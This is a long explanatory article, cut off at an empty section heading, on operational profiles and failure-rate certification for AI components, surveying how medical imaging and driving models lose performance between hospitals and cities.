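# Differences in AI performance between hospitals and between cities, and what they mean for certifying against one operational profile

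## Operational profiles and why a safety claim depends on one

An operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions that a system meets in use. Reliability engineers use it to predict failures from test results. If the tests follow the same distribution as later use, the share of tests that fail estimates the share of uses that will fail. The idea developed around telephone software at Bell Labs. It now matters for learned components, whose behaviour comes from training data and not from rules that a programmer wrote. Radiology departments use them to flag findings on scans, and automated vehicles use them to recognise pedestrians and traffic lights.

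A maker who wants approval for an AI product often has to defend a number, such as a failure rate below one in a thousand inputs. That number holds for one distribution of inputs, called an operational profile, but the product is used at many sites, which may be hospitals, clinics, cities or countries, each with its own inputs. Hospitals own different scanners and treat different patients, and cities differ in their roads, weather and drivers. Whether one operational profile can support one certificate for all sites depends on how much the sites differ and how much of the claim still holds despite those differences.

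### Musa's profile

John Musa, a software manager at Bell Labs and one of the founders of software reliability engineering, introduced the operational profile with two colleagues in a 1987 book. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, called it "a quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". Musa (1996), in *The Operational Profile*, wrote that the aim was to make testing as realistic as possible, so that the resulting reliability figures would be realistic too.

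Musa's teaching example, described in StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, was Fone Follower, a disguised AT&T product that forwarded a subscriber's calls to whatever number the subscriber had entered for that time. Musa listed the tasks the system performs, such as processing a fax call or auditing part of the number database, and gave each task its probability of occurrence. This list is the operational profile. Fax calls made up 17% of use, so 85 of the 500 test cases went to them. In his experience, the probabilities were seldom hard to find, because the business case for a new product already has to estimate how much customers will use each function.

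The frequencies matter because faults differ enormously in how often users run into them, so a bug count without the profile is nearly useless for forecasting failures. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a 1984 study of nine large IBM products by E. N. Adams, who found that about a third of the observed faults belonged to a class that caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Repairing a hundred such faults removes 0.02 failures a year, while repairing a single fault that causes a failure every five years removes 0.2.

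### The probability of failure on demand

The same reasoning gives a formula. Let x stand for any input (engineers call it a demand), let P(x) be the probability that the next input is x, and let f(x) equal 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is then

pfd = Σ P(x) · f(x), summed over all inputs x.

The sum adds up the probabilities of exactly those inputs on which the system fails. The software fixes f and the users fix P, so two hospitals that run identical code share f and can still have different pfds. In this simple form the formula presupposes a frozen version of the system that gives the same output every time for the same input, and an accurate way to tell failure from success, which testers call an oracle. (IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions in electronic systems, also has an average pfd for the time during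 which a safety function is unavailable. As *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* explains, that quantity mainly concerns hardware, with its repair times and proof tests, and it is a different thing.)

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies the formula to machine-learning classifiers and calls the result the probability of misclassification per random input. The sum becomes an integral, and the profile becomes a probability density over the whole input space. For photographs or scans, that space contains every possible arrangement of pixels, so nobody can write the density down. Dong and colleagues estimate it from data collected in operation. In practice, the profile of an imaging model is a dataset, and whoever collects the dataset also chooses which site it represents.

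Driving adds two complications. A vehicle runs continuously, so assessors usually count failures per mile or per hour, or treat a whole trip or a single traffic scene as one demand. Its maker also publishes an operational design domain, the conditions under which the vehicle should operate. Readers easily mistake this for a profile, but it doesn't include how often the conditions occur. Two cities can both lie inside a domain that includes rain, even if it rains on one day in twenty in the first and one day in three in the second. Zhao points out that a reliability claim needs these probabilities as well as the list of conditions.

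Since nobody can enumerate every image, assessors sort inputs into demand classes, non-overlapping kinds such as night scenes or scans from one scanner model. If class i makes up a share p_i of all demands and the system fails on a fraction q_i of that class, then

pfd = Σ p_i · q_i, summed over all classes i.

Bishop and Povyakalo's *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (2016) applies this weighted average to the protection systems that shut down nuclear reactors, where each class is one kind of plant incident.

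### What a run without failures supports

Safety-critical systems should fail so rarely that testers see no failures at all, and they then need to know what a clean record is worth. Suppose they draw N demands independently from the profile and the system passes every one. If its true pfd is q, the chance of a single pass is 1 − q, and the chance of N passes in a row is (1 − q)^N. A large q makes a clean run unlikely. The testers choose a small probability α, say 0.05, and rule out every value of q that would have produced the clean run with a probability below α. The largest value that they cannot rule out is the solution of

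(1 − q)^N = α.

Solving for N gives N = ln α / ln(1 − q), which for small q is very nearly ln(1/α) / q. The numerator is about 3.0 for α = 0.05 and about 4.6 for α = 0.01. To claim a pfd below 0.001, testers therefore need about 3,000 failure-free demands at 95% confidence and about 4,600 at 99%. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, tabulate the same figures and extend them to smaller pfds. Every tenfold improvement in the claim requires ten times as many tests, so a pfd below 0.0001 takes 30,000 at 95% confidence. Engineers tested the computer-based protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor on 5,000 simulated demands to support a claimed pfd of 0.001.

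The 95% is a property of the procedure, meaning that a system with a pfd of 0.001 or worse would survive 3,000 tests without a failure at most about one time in twenty. Ladkin and Littlewood interpret it more loosely as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true, which strictly requires some prior belief about the system. On either reading, the percentage accounts only for chance in which tests were drawn from the testers' profile, not for whether that profile was the right one.

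That question falls to the conditions of the calculation. IEC 61508 has five for systems that act on demand, and Bishop and Povyakalo list them:

- the distribution of the test data equals the distribution of demands in operation;
- the test runs are statistically independent with respect to the cause of a failure;
- an adequate mechanism detects any failure that occurs;
- there are more than 100 tests;
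- none of them fails.

A reactor protection system can meet most of these conditions. It resets after each shutdown, so every test starts from the same state, and the right response to a simulated incident is nearly always to shut the reactor down, so a failure is easy to spot. If a test fails, the engineers correct the software and restart the count. Learned components meet the conditions less well. Several scans may come from one patient or one scanner, and neighbouring miles of a drive share the same road and weather, so 3,000 images can hold much less information than 3,000 independent ones. The oracle is often a human label, which may be wrong.

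A change of site breaks the condition on the distribution. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the future distribution must be identical to the tested one, not merely similar. Their example is software with a maintenance mode in which it no longer performs its critical function. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. The maker's records contain no such episodes, because nobody counts maintenance as use. A new customer's inputs match the records except that the combination occasionally turns up, so the software occasionally fails despite its clean history.

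Musa was far more relaxed about errors in the profile. He wrote in StickyMinds that having a profile far outweighs not having one, even with errors in the occurrence rates, and he adjusted the test frequencies so that critical operations got more attention than their share of use. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Musa was mainly deciding how to allocate testing effort, and a rough profile is good enough for that. A numerical claim needs a more accurate profile, and the smaller the number claimed, the smaller the tolerable error. If the fatal combination makes up one demand in a hundred at the new customer, the pfd there is at least 0.01, ten times a claimed 0.001, although 99% of the profile is unchanged. "Identical" is stricter than the arithmetic requires, but for a claim of 0.001, "similar" has to mean that the frequencies of the inputs that cause failure match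 to within a fraction of 0.1% of demands, and the testers do not know which inputs those are.

### One detector at two sites

An invented example shows how this affects a certificate. A detector fails on 1 in 1,000 clear images and 1 in 50 poor ones. Poor images make up 2% of the images at site A and 20% at site B. The regulator's limit is a pfd of 0.004. The table also gives the result for a test pool with equal numbers of images from both sites.

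| | Share of poor images | Contribution of clear images | Contribution of poor images | pfd | Limit of 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 2% | 0.00098 | 0.00040 | 0.0014 | met |
| Site B | 20% | 0.00080 | 0.00400 | 0.0048 | missed |
| Equal pool | 11% | 0.00089 | 0.00220 | 0.0031 | met |

The pooled figure of 0.0031 is the true pfd for an image drawn at random from the pool, and a larger pool in the same proportions would confirm it. But neither hospital's images come in those proportions, and patients at site B face a risk about 50% higher than the one on the certificate. The detector exceeds the limit wherever more than about 16% of images are poor.

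The failure-free test does not protect against this. Claiming a pfd of 0.004 at 95% confidence takes 748 tests without a failure. On images from site A, the detector has about a 36% chance of passing, and the resulting claim is true there. On images from site B, the chance is under 3%. A maker who tests at A, reports the result honestly and then sells to B violates only the statistical condition that images from the two sites have the same distribution.

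Only the proportions of clear and poor images changed between A and B. This is a mix shift, in which the frequency of each demand class differs between sites but the failure rate within each class stays the same. As long as the classes are the right ones, the new hospital can calculate its own pfd without observing any failures, by measuring its proportion of poor images and using it in the weighted average.

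A third site, C, might have 2% poor images, the same as A, but a scanner from another manufacturer. Clear images from that scanner look clear to a radiologist, but the detector fails on 1 in 200 of them. The pfd at C is about 0.0053, worse than at B, even though C has the same mix of images as A. This is a within-class shift, a change between sites in the failure rate on the same demand class. Counting clear and poor images will not reveal it, so somebody has to run the detector on images from site C whose correct answers are known.

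Whether a difference counts as mix shift or within-class shift depends on how finely the assessors divide the classes. If they had made "clear image from the other manufacturer's scanner" its own class, the trouble at C would count as a mix shift. If every input were its own class, a deterministic system would either always or never fail on each class, and every shift would be a mix shift, but no assessor has enough data to work at that resolution. Within-class shift therefore covers whatever differences the chosen classes leave out, and its size depends as much on the classes as on the sites.

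### What "no single profile exists" can mean

Engineers and critics who say that a product has no single operational profile may mean quite different things, and the remedy depends on which they mean.

They may mean that one profile exists but the testers have estimated it badly. A reactor has one set of incident frequencies, but some incidents are so rare that an estimate of one in a million could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Better records help in this case. Bishop and Povyakalo derive how much the failure bound loosens when the estimate is wrong.

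Or they may mean that each site has its own profile, as in the example of the detector. Pooling more data from all sites then gives a more precise figure for a mixture that no site has. AT&T's engineers had met this problem by the early 1990s. Juhlin (1992), in *Implementing operational profiles to measure system reliability*, split a profile into a configuration profile and a usage profile, to reduce the broad variation among customers to a set of test environments that a commercial project could afford to build. Musa likewise told testers to treat versions of a product for different environments as systems that may need separate tests. Neither expected one profile to cover every customer, but both were working with a handful of configurations known in advance, whereas a maker of imaging software often doesn't know which hospitals will buy it.

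A profile can also change over time at a single site, as when a hospital replaces its scanner or a city allows electric scooters on its streets. A claim about such a site needs a date and a rule for when it expires. IEC 61508 touches on this where it treats software as "proven in use" based on its past record. IEC is revising that material for the third edition of Part 7.

The latest restatement of the old idea comes from Xingyu Zhao, a reliability researcher at Wuhan University and the University of Warwick who also co-wrote the paper by Dong and colleagues. Zhao argues that reliability belongs to a system together with its users. Two people can run the same program, and one may enter inputs that trigger a fault every day while the other hardly ever does. They may also disagree about what counts as a failure. He cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension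 test set and 55.2% on another. A user who drew 90% of their questions from the first set and 10% from the second would see errors on about 13% of them, and a user with the opposite mix would see errors on about 41%. Both mixes are assumptions, as were the ones in the evaluation.

Zhao also takes an example of variation within one class from language models. Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed the formatting of prompts without changing their meaning, and the accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, changed by as much as 76 percentage points. The effect in service depends on which formats people actually type, which the experiment did not measure. Zhao proposes a second distribution beneath the profile to record how often users express the same demand in each of its possible forms.

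Zhao wants certificates to name the users, the unit of use, the failures that count, the version of the system and the changes that void the claim. In his example, a company accepts a customer-support model for billing disputes only if the upper 95% confidence bound on serious failures per conversation is below 2.5%. A model with an estimated rate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9% would fail. The figures are invented, and Zhao says nobody has yet validated the scheme as a whole. His evidence comes from language models, where the profile can differ from one user to the next. For imaging and driving models, evaluators need to measure how much the profile and the failure rates differ between sites.

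## Imaging models tested at hospitals that did not train them

Most evidence on how the performance of imaging models differs between hospitals comes from external validation, which tests a finished model on data from a site that supplied no training data. This measures how performance changes when the data distribution changes. Internal validation, an easier alternative, tests the model on images held back from the training hospitals, so a good result supports a claim about those hospitals only.

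For years, many developers skipped external validation, which tests a model on data from hospitals that did not train it. *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning in medical imaging*, a systematic review from 2021, found many studies that relied on internal data alone and warned that their accuracy figures may be too high. External validation became the standard test because a network that has learned something peculiar to its own hospital easily passes an internal test.

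Nearly all of these studies report the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that the model gives a random X-ray with the disease a higher score than a random X-ray without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Researchers like the AUC for comparing hospitals because it doesn't depend on an operating threshold (the score above which the model reports a finding) and, within one hospital, doesn't change merely because the disease is more common. A pfd depends on both the threshold and how common the disease is.

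### One pneumonia detector at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, knew of no earlier study that had tested radiology networks on outside data. They gathered 158,323 frontal chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. They trained DenseNet-121, a standard image-recognition network, on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together. No patient appeared in both the training and the test images, and they used the Indiana images only to test the pneumonia networks.

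| Training images | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on the NIH and Mount Sinai pool | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Zech and colleagues made five comparisons between a network's score inside its training system and its score outside, and the outside score was significantly worse in three. The other two comparisons involved Indiana, where only 39 images showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the NIH network's score there was 0.644 to 0.807, which is wide enough to be consistent with a serious loss.

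The highest score in the table, 0.931, is the least useful. The network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images earned it on the two hospitals' pooled images, but scored only 0.733 at NIH and 0.805 at Mount Sinai. The pooled score was higher because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of images had the label, than at NIH, where 1.2% did. As a result, about 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. If one image of each kind is drawn at random, there is a 73% chance that the one with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH. A rule that looks only at the hospital ranks all of those pairs correctly. In another 25% of draws, both images come from the same hospital, and the rule gets half of them right by chance. Its expected score is therefore about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a rule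 on the test images and measured 0.861.

In the invented example of the detector at sites A and B, the pooled pfd lay between the values for the two sites. But a pooled AUC can be higher than the AUC at every hospital in the pool, so a maker who reports the pooled figure may be describing performance that no hospital will get. Pooling the training data may still have helped, since the jointly trained network also had the best score in Indiana, but the intervals there are too wide to be sure.

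### Shortcut learning

A network can only exploit the difference between hospitals if it can tell them apart. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital system from the X-ray alone. It was right for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.59% of Indiana images. They divided each NIH image into 49 regions, and on average 36 of these were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The corners were especially informative, because technicians place a metal token there to mark the patient's left or right side, and the tokens differ between hospitals.

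The same thing happened inside Mount Sinai. A network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 images. The researchers later worked out that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored images from one kind with black and white inverted. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). So a model trained and tested at one hospital can still learn to recognise departments.

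Recognising a hospital is harmless if the network doesn't use that information to predict pneumonia. To find out whether it does, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had 5% pneumonia overall, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on the pool of both | AUC at Indiana |
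|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When knowing which hospital an image came from did not help predict pneumonia, the network performed about equally well on the pooled data and in Indiana. The more the hospital helped predict pneumonia, the better the network did on the pooled data, but it did no better in Indiana. This is shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Training favors any feature that lowers the error, and a metal token is easier to detect than a faint shadow on a lung.

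The experiment is stronger evidence that the shortcut inflated internal scores than that it made the network worse at a new hospital, which remains somewhat open. The Indiana scores fall as the imbalance grows, but the intervals overlap (0.552 to 0.730 for the most imbalanced set, 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced one), and the significance tests only compare each network's pooled score with its own Indiana score.

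External validation catches a shortcut only if the shortcut fails at the new hospital. Zech and colleagues cite chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung and which therefore often appear on X-rays labelled with that condition. A network that detects the tube instead of the collapsed lung would do well at almost any hospital but could miss the condition in untreated patients arriving at an emergency department.

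### What the Yu review counted

Results from three hospital systems and one disease can't show how common such losses are. For *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (2022), Yu, Mohajer and Eng collected every peer-reviewed study they could find that was published between January 2015 and April 2021 and tested a deep-learning algorithm for image-based diagnosis on outside data. They found 83 studies of 86 algorithms. Performance fell for 70 of the algorithms (81%). On a scale from 0 to 1, the drop was at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms (49%) and at least 0.10 for 21 (24%).

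Few algorithms gained much. The breakdown in AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, a trade report on the review, works out to three algorithms that gained between 0.05 and 0.10, one that gained more, and 40 that changed by less than 0.05 in either direction. Sixteen algorithms did not decline, so at most 19% improved.

Falls of 0.05 or more outnumber gains of that size by 42 to 4. The external datasets were significantly smaller than the development datasets, which makes large swings more likely, but noise does not produce such a ratio because it would push about as many algorithms up as down. Part of the fall may still have nothing to do with hospitals, because developers who try many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best on their own test images will get an inflated internal score.

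The few gains in performance are suspect too. Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* quotes a warning from Yu and colleagues that an outside dataset may consist of easy cases or may contain text or markers that reveal the diagnosis. The algorithm with the largest gain was tested on a public set of breast ultrasound images with very straightforward examples.

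Yu and colleagues found no study features associated with larger or smaller losses. Neither the size of the development dataset nor the number of institutions behind it had a statistically significant effect, which is some evidence against the common advice to train on many hospitals. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a much smaller review, supports that advice: one of its studies used data from five hospitals and lost only about 1.2% in accuracy on outside data. But that review rests on a handful of reports, and the Yu review mixed body parts, diseases and performance measures, which could easily have hidden a moderate effect. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that this variety also kept them from combining the results into one average loss.

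### Good ranking with a bad threshold

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, a newer type of network, on chest X-rays from the NIH hospital in the United States. They fixed an operating threshold for each finding on the NIH data, then ran both networks on 720 X-rays from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi.

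The networks performed well by AUC at hospitals that did not train them. DenseNet-121's average AUC fell from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford over the eight findings that the two label sets share. Over ten findings, it rose from 0.829 at NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi. The transformer's results were similar.

At the fixed thresholds, DenseNet-121 detected 42.4% of the NIH images with oedema (fluid in the lungs) but only 0.8% of those at Stanford, which is one image out of 121. Its sensitivity for an enlarged heart fell from 40.9% to 13.6%. Its AUC at Stanford was above 0.82 for both conditions, so it still ranked sick patients above healthy ones most of the time, but almost all the images with oedema scored below the threshold for reporting it. The transformer reported no oedema at all. Some sensitivities were higher at Stanford, such as the transformer's for atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue),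 which rose from 49.5% to 70.0%.

The two kinds of shift can be separated in the oedema figures. At NIH, 2.2% of the images showed oedema and the network missed 57.6% of those, so missed cases made up about 1.3% of all images. At Stanford, 16.8% showed oedema and the network missed 99.2% of those, so missed cases made up 16.7% of all images, a rate about thirteen times higher. If only the frequency of oedema had changed, a pure mix shift, the rate would have risen to 9.7%. The rest of the increase comes from within-class shift, which a hospital could not have predicted from the NIH sensitivity and its own frequency of oedema. A full pfd would also have to include false alarms, and the two hospitals' labels came from different procedures, so the factor of thirteen is rough.

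In a milder case, Zech and colleagues chose a new threshold on each test set so that every network caught about 95% of pneumonias, which a hospital can do only if it has labelled cases of its own. The Mount Sinai network then cleared 43% of the healthy patients at Mount Sinai but only 9% in Indiana, although its AUC was not significantly lower in Indiana (0.756, against 0.802 at Mount Sinai). The 9% is imprecise because Indiana had only 39 pneumonias, so the threshold depends on the scores of one or two difficult images. Still, a tool that flags nine in ten healthy people is of little use for screening, and the AUC does not show this problem.

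Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether doctors at the new hospital could spot wrong answers using saliency maps, the heatmaps that show which part of an image drove the score. They measured how concentrated each map was on the chest, on the theory that a model relying on the wrong part of the image is more likely to be wrong. In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's reported findings were false. Keeping the half whose maps were most concentrated on the chest reduced this to 50.3%, and keeping the half in which the model was most confident reduced it to 42.1%. At NIH, selecting findings by their maps gave slightly worse results than keeping them all. A safeguard that developers calibrate at the training hospital may therefore not work at another hospital.

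### Foundation models

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on a broad collection of images, usually without diagnostic labels. They often leave it unchanged and train only a small classifier on its features, the numbers it computes for each image. Features learned from so many sources might be less specific to one hospital.

In *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, Luu and Tuchinov (2026) tested eight frozen sets of features, four of them from foundation models, on 4,167 brain scans from 17 public datasets. For each set of features, they trained a simple classifier on 16 datasets and tested it on the one left out. The task was to name the type of MRI scan, which is far easier than a diagnosis. Every set of features was good enough for this within a single dataset, but most failed on an unseen one. Two foundation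 models built for brain scans, BrainIAC and BrainFM, did no better than an untrained network, while 3DINO and SAM-Med3D, which were trained on scans of many organs, transferred well.

Luu and Tuchinov give a geometric explanation for why scan-type classifiers transfer poorly between datasets. Each scan is a point in a space of features, and the classifier learns the direction that leads from one scan type to another. In most feature sets, that direction differs from one dataset to the next. Subtracting a new dataset's average did not help, because it corrects only a shift of the whole dataset. They also removed the signs of a scan's origin with four different methods, and none improved the transfer of scan type. These results don't directly measure diagnostic performance, since disease labels hardly overlap between the datasets, but it is hard to see why features that fail on scan type should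 be trusted to diagnose a tumour.

Microscope slides also strongly reflect the hospital they came from. In *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026), a study of stomach tissue, a simple classifier identified the hospital from foundation-model features with 91% accuracy, compared with 52% for always guessing the most common hospital. All ten pathology models in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) strongly encoded the medical centre, and according to Luu and Tuchinov, their errors were related to the centre.

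It is unclear how much this matters. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) applied the same kind of test to an untrained network and to the raw image, and found that the site could be identified from both. Any difference in equipment leaves traces in the pixels, so a classifier that finds them shows only that the information is there. Zech and colleagues had to vary the pneumonia rates to show that a network used it. 3DINO and SAM-Med3D transfer because they represent the scan type in a similar way in every dataset, whether or not the dataset can still be identified.

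The most favourable evidence comes from chest X-rays. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* covers five networks trained on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, and tested on the NIH collection and Stanford's CheXpert. Their AUC was only 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points lower on the outside collections than on MIMIC-CXR. Some of the networks had started from DINOv3, a recent foundation model for general images, but the one with the smallest drop had started from ImageNet, the photograph collection that Zech and colleagues also used for pretraining. Newer pretraining is therefore probably not the reason the drops were small. Shin, Marshall and Komorowski (2025), in *Benchmarking CXR Foundation Models With Publicly Available MIMIC-CXR and NIH-CXR14 Datasets*, also reported strong stability across datasets for the model CXR-Foundation, although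 similar scores on two datasets do not show that a classifier fitted on one would work on the other.

In mammography the losses were larger. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports that AUC fell by an average of 0.12 on images from Emory University and the vendor iCAD. Every model tested did worse on these external images, whatever its design.

Some developers avoid the problem by retraining at each hospital. *nnFoundation* (2026) describes a set of pretrained models for three-dimensional scans that outside academic and industrial partners adapted to their own data. The adapted models outperformed models trained from scratch, most clearly where data were scarce. This shows that a pretrained model can be a useful starting point at new sites. However, the partners ended up with different finished models, so a failure rate measured at one partner is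 no evidence about the failure rate at another.

### Reports of consistent performance

The best evidence that a finished product can perform well at hospitals that did not train it comes from a fracture detector. According to AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals*, researchers led from Erasmus MC in Rotterdam tested RBfracture, a commercial device that finds broken bones in the limbs, at academic hospitals in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands. The study, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, included 500 consecutive adult patients with a suspected fracture from each hospital, which is much closer to an operational profile than a hand-picked test set. Sensitivity ranged from 80% to 86% and specificity from 93% to 96%, with no significant difference between the hospitals. Clinicians who used the device also detected 11 percentage points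 more fractures.

The design is good because the study tested the same device on ordinary patients in three countries, but the study's conclusion is weaker than the word "consistent" suggests. Sensitivity is measured only on patients who have a fracture. If each hospital had 200 of them (an assumed figure), the margin of error on the difference between two hospitals would be about seven percentage points, so a six-point gap would not be statistically significant. Yet a device with 80% sensitivity misses over 40% more fractures than one with 86% (20% against 14%).

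The overall figures also do not show a large difference within one demand class. For wrists, hands and fingers, the device detected 75% of fractures at one hospital and 91% and 94% at the other two, a statistically significant gap. It was roughly three to four times as likely to miss a hand fracture at the first hospital. This looks like a within-class shift, unless that hospital's hand fractures were harder to detect. A certificate for the device as a whole could be accurate at all three hospitals and still mislead a hand clinic at one of them. The researchers plan to measure performance before and after calibrating the device locally.

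A meta-analysis of brain haemorrhage detection makes a broader claim on weaker grounds. Alexopoulos, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, combined 51 studies of algorithms that look for bleeding on CT scans. They found an average sensitivity of 92.5% on private datasets, mostly from single hospitals, and 93.2% on public ones, and took the similarity as a sign of "robust generalizability". (Their abstract has 94.4% and 94.5% for the same comparison, and they do not explain the discrepancy.)

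The studies on private data and the studies on public data tested different algorithms. Suppose algorithm X detects 95% of bleeds at hospital 1 and 70% at hospital 2, while algorithm Y does the reverse. If the developers of each publish a test only from the hospital where it works, the published average is 95% at both hospitals, even though each algorithm detects only 70% of bleeds at the other hospital. Only testing the same algorithm at both hospitals could reveal this. The split between private and public data also does not match the split between hospitals that trained an algorithm and hospitals that did not. Of the 39 studies on public data, 36 relied on one dataset, from a competition run by the Radiological Society of North America, and many algorithms may well have been trained on part of it.

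Alexopoulos and colleagues' table also points to large differences. Their prediction intervals, the ranges in which a new study's results should fall, run from 74% to 98% for sensitivity and from 70% to 99% for specificity. Some of that spread comes from weak algorithms rather than difficult hospitals, and the data are not enough to separate the two.

The same objection applies when a pooled comparison shows a loss. *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* found an average AUC of 0.93 across 15 studies with internal tests and 0.90 across eight with external tests. The two groups cover different sets of algorithms, so the gap of 0.03 doesn't measure how much performance any one algorithm lost.

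### Causes of a drop, and which drops reach print

When the same algorithm does worse at a new hospital, the external test alone can't show why, because the patients, scanners and labels all change together. In Zech and colleagues' data, most Mount Sinai images came from portable machines at the bedsides of inpatients, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The definition of a case also differed, because the software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted a case of pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

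Differences in labeling can hide a loss in performance as well as create an apparent one. Chapagai and colleagues think the AUC rose in Hanoi because five radiologists had agreed on the labels there, whereas software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports. If cleaner labels can add 0.06 to the AUC, they can also hide a real loss of 0.06, so an equal AUC at two hospitals does not prove that the model works equally well at both. Finding the cause of a difference in performance takes experiments that change the scanner, the patients or the threshold separately.

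Selective publication distorts the record, but nobody has established in which direction. Developers who see a poor external result may leave it out, which would make the real losses larger than the published ones. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found external validation in only 18.8% of its studies. Those studies had slightly better scores on average, though the difference was not statistically significant, and the reviewers suggest that teams with stronger models may be more willing to run an outside test. Dramatic failures are also easy to publish, which would make the published losses larger than the real ones. In the Yu review, performance fell for 81% of the 86 algorithms, but the review covers only algorithms whose developers ran an outside test and published the result.

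The choice of hospitals is just as selective. Researchers use public collections, which is why the NIH chest X-rays appear in the work of Zech and colleagues, Chapagai and colleagues, Shin and colleagues and the MIMIC-CXR experiment. These four results share patients and noisy labels, so they provide less evidence than four independent tests would about how models perform at other hospitals. Few studies include small hospitals without a research department, although these hospitals are among the likely buyers.

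## Driving models tested in cities and countries they were not trained in

Companies that publish driving data for research record it in a handful of cities, using cars with cameras and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances). Researchers usually split each dataset into training and test data without regard to where the recordings were made. Such a test resembles internal validation at a hospital, because the traffic is new to the model but the city, and often the street, is not. Some studies instead test the model in another city or country, while others stay in the same city but test on new streets.

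### A German car detector in America

In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested car detectors on data from places that had supplied no training data. They trained one detector on KITTI, a dataset recorded around Karlsruhe by day in clear weather, and the others on four newer datasets, three from American cities and one from Boston and Singapore. The detectors use lidar data to draw a three-dimensional box around each car. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is more than 70% of the volume the two cover together. The score, average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and rises as the detector finds more cars with fewer false alarms.

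The detector trained on German data scored 11.9 on the easiest cars in Waymo's collection, which comes from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco, while a detector trained on Waymo's own data scored 85.3. Comparing the boxes only as seen from above, which ignores height, raised the scores to 45.2 and 90.1.

Wang and colleagues traced most of the loss to the size of cars. The best-selling vehicle in the United States was a Ford pickup about five metres long, while in Germany it was a Volkswagen Golf about four metres long. In an invented example, a detector finds a pickup but draws a box that is 20% too short, 10% too narrow and 10% too low. Seen from above, the overlap is at most 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, which passes. With height included it is at most 65%, which fails, so the detector gets no credit for a vehicle that it found and placed roughly right. When the researchers corrected the boxes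 and the lidar points for the average car size in the new place, the score on easy cars rose by 41.4 points. These averages are easy to get from vehicle registrations or sales figures.

Differences in car size probably don't explain all of the drop in performance, because the fleets also carried different lidars. In bird's-eye view, the German detector scored 81.7 on a collection from Palo Alto but 45.2 on Waymo's, part of which comes from neighbouring Mountain View. Cars in the two towns are very unlikely to differ enough to explain that gap. Some test sites are also harder than others. The detector trained in Boston and Singapore, on data from a sparser lidar, did better on Waymo's cars (78.8) than on those in its own collection (73.4). The comparison covers only cars, so it doesn't show whether pedestrian detection declines as much abroad.

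Researchers who build maps from camera images noticed that most of their test streets were also training streets. In the standard division of nuScenes, a dataset collected in Boston and Singapore, the overlap is about 85%. When the test streets were new, the accuracy of one mapping model, MapTRv2, fell from 61.5 to 26.7. It remained unclear whether end-to-end models, the subject of much recent research, also benefit from knowing the street. These networks turn camera images directly into the path the car should follow over the next few seconds.

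### Streets that the model already knew

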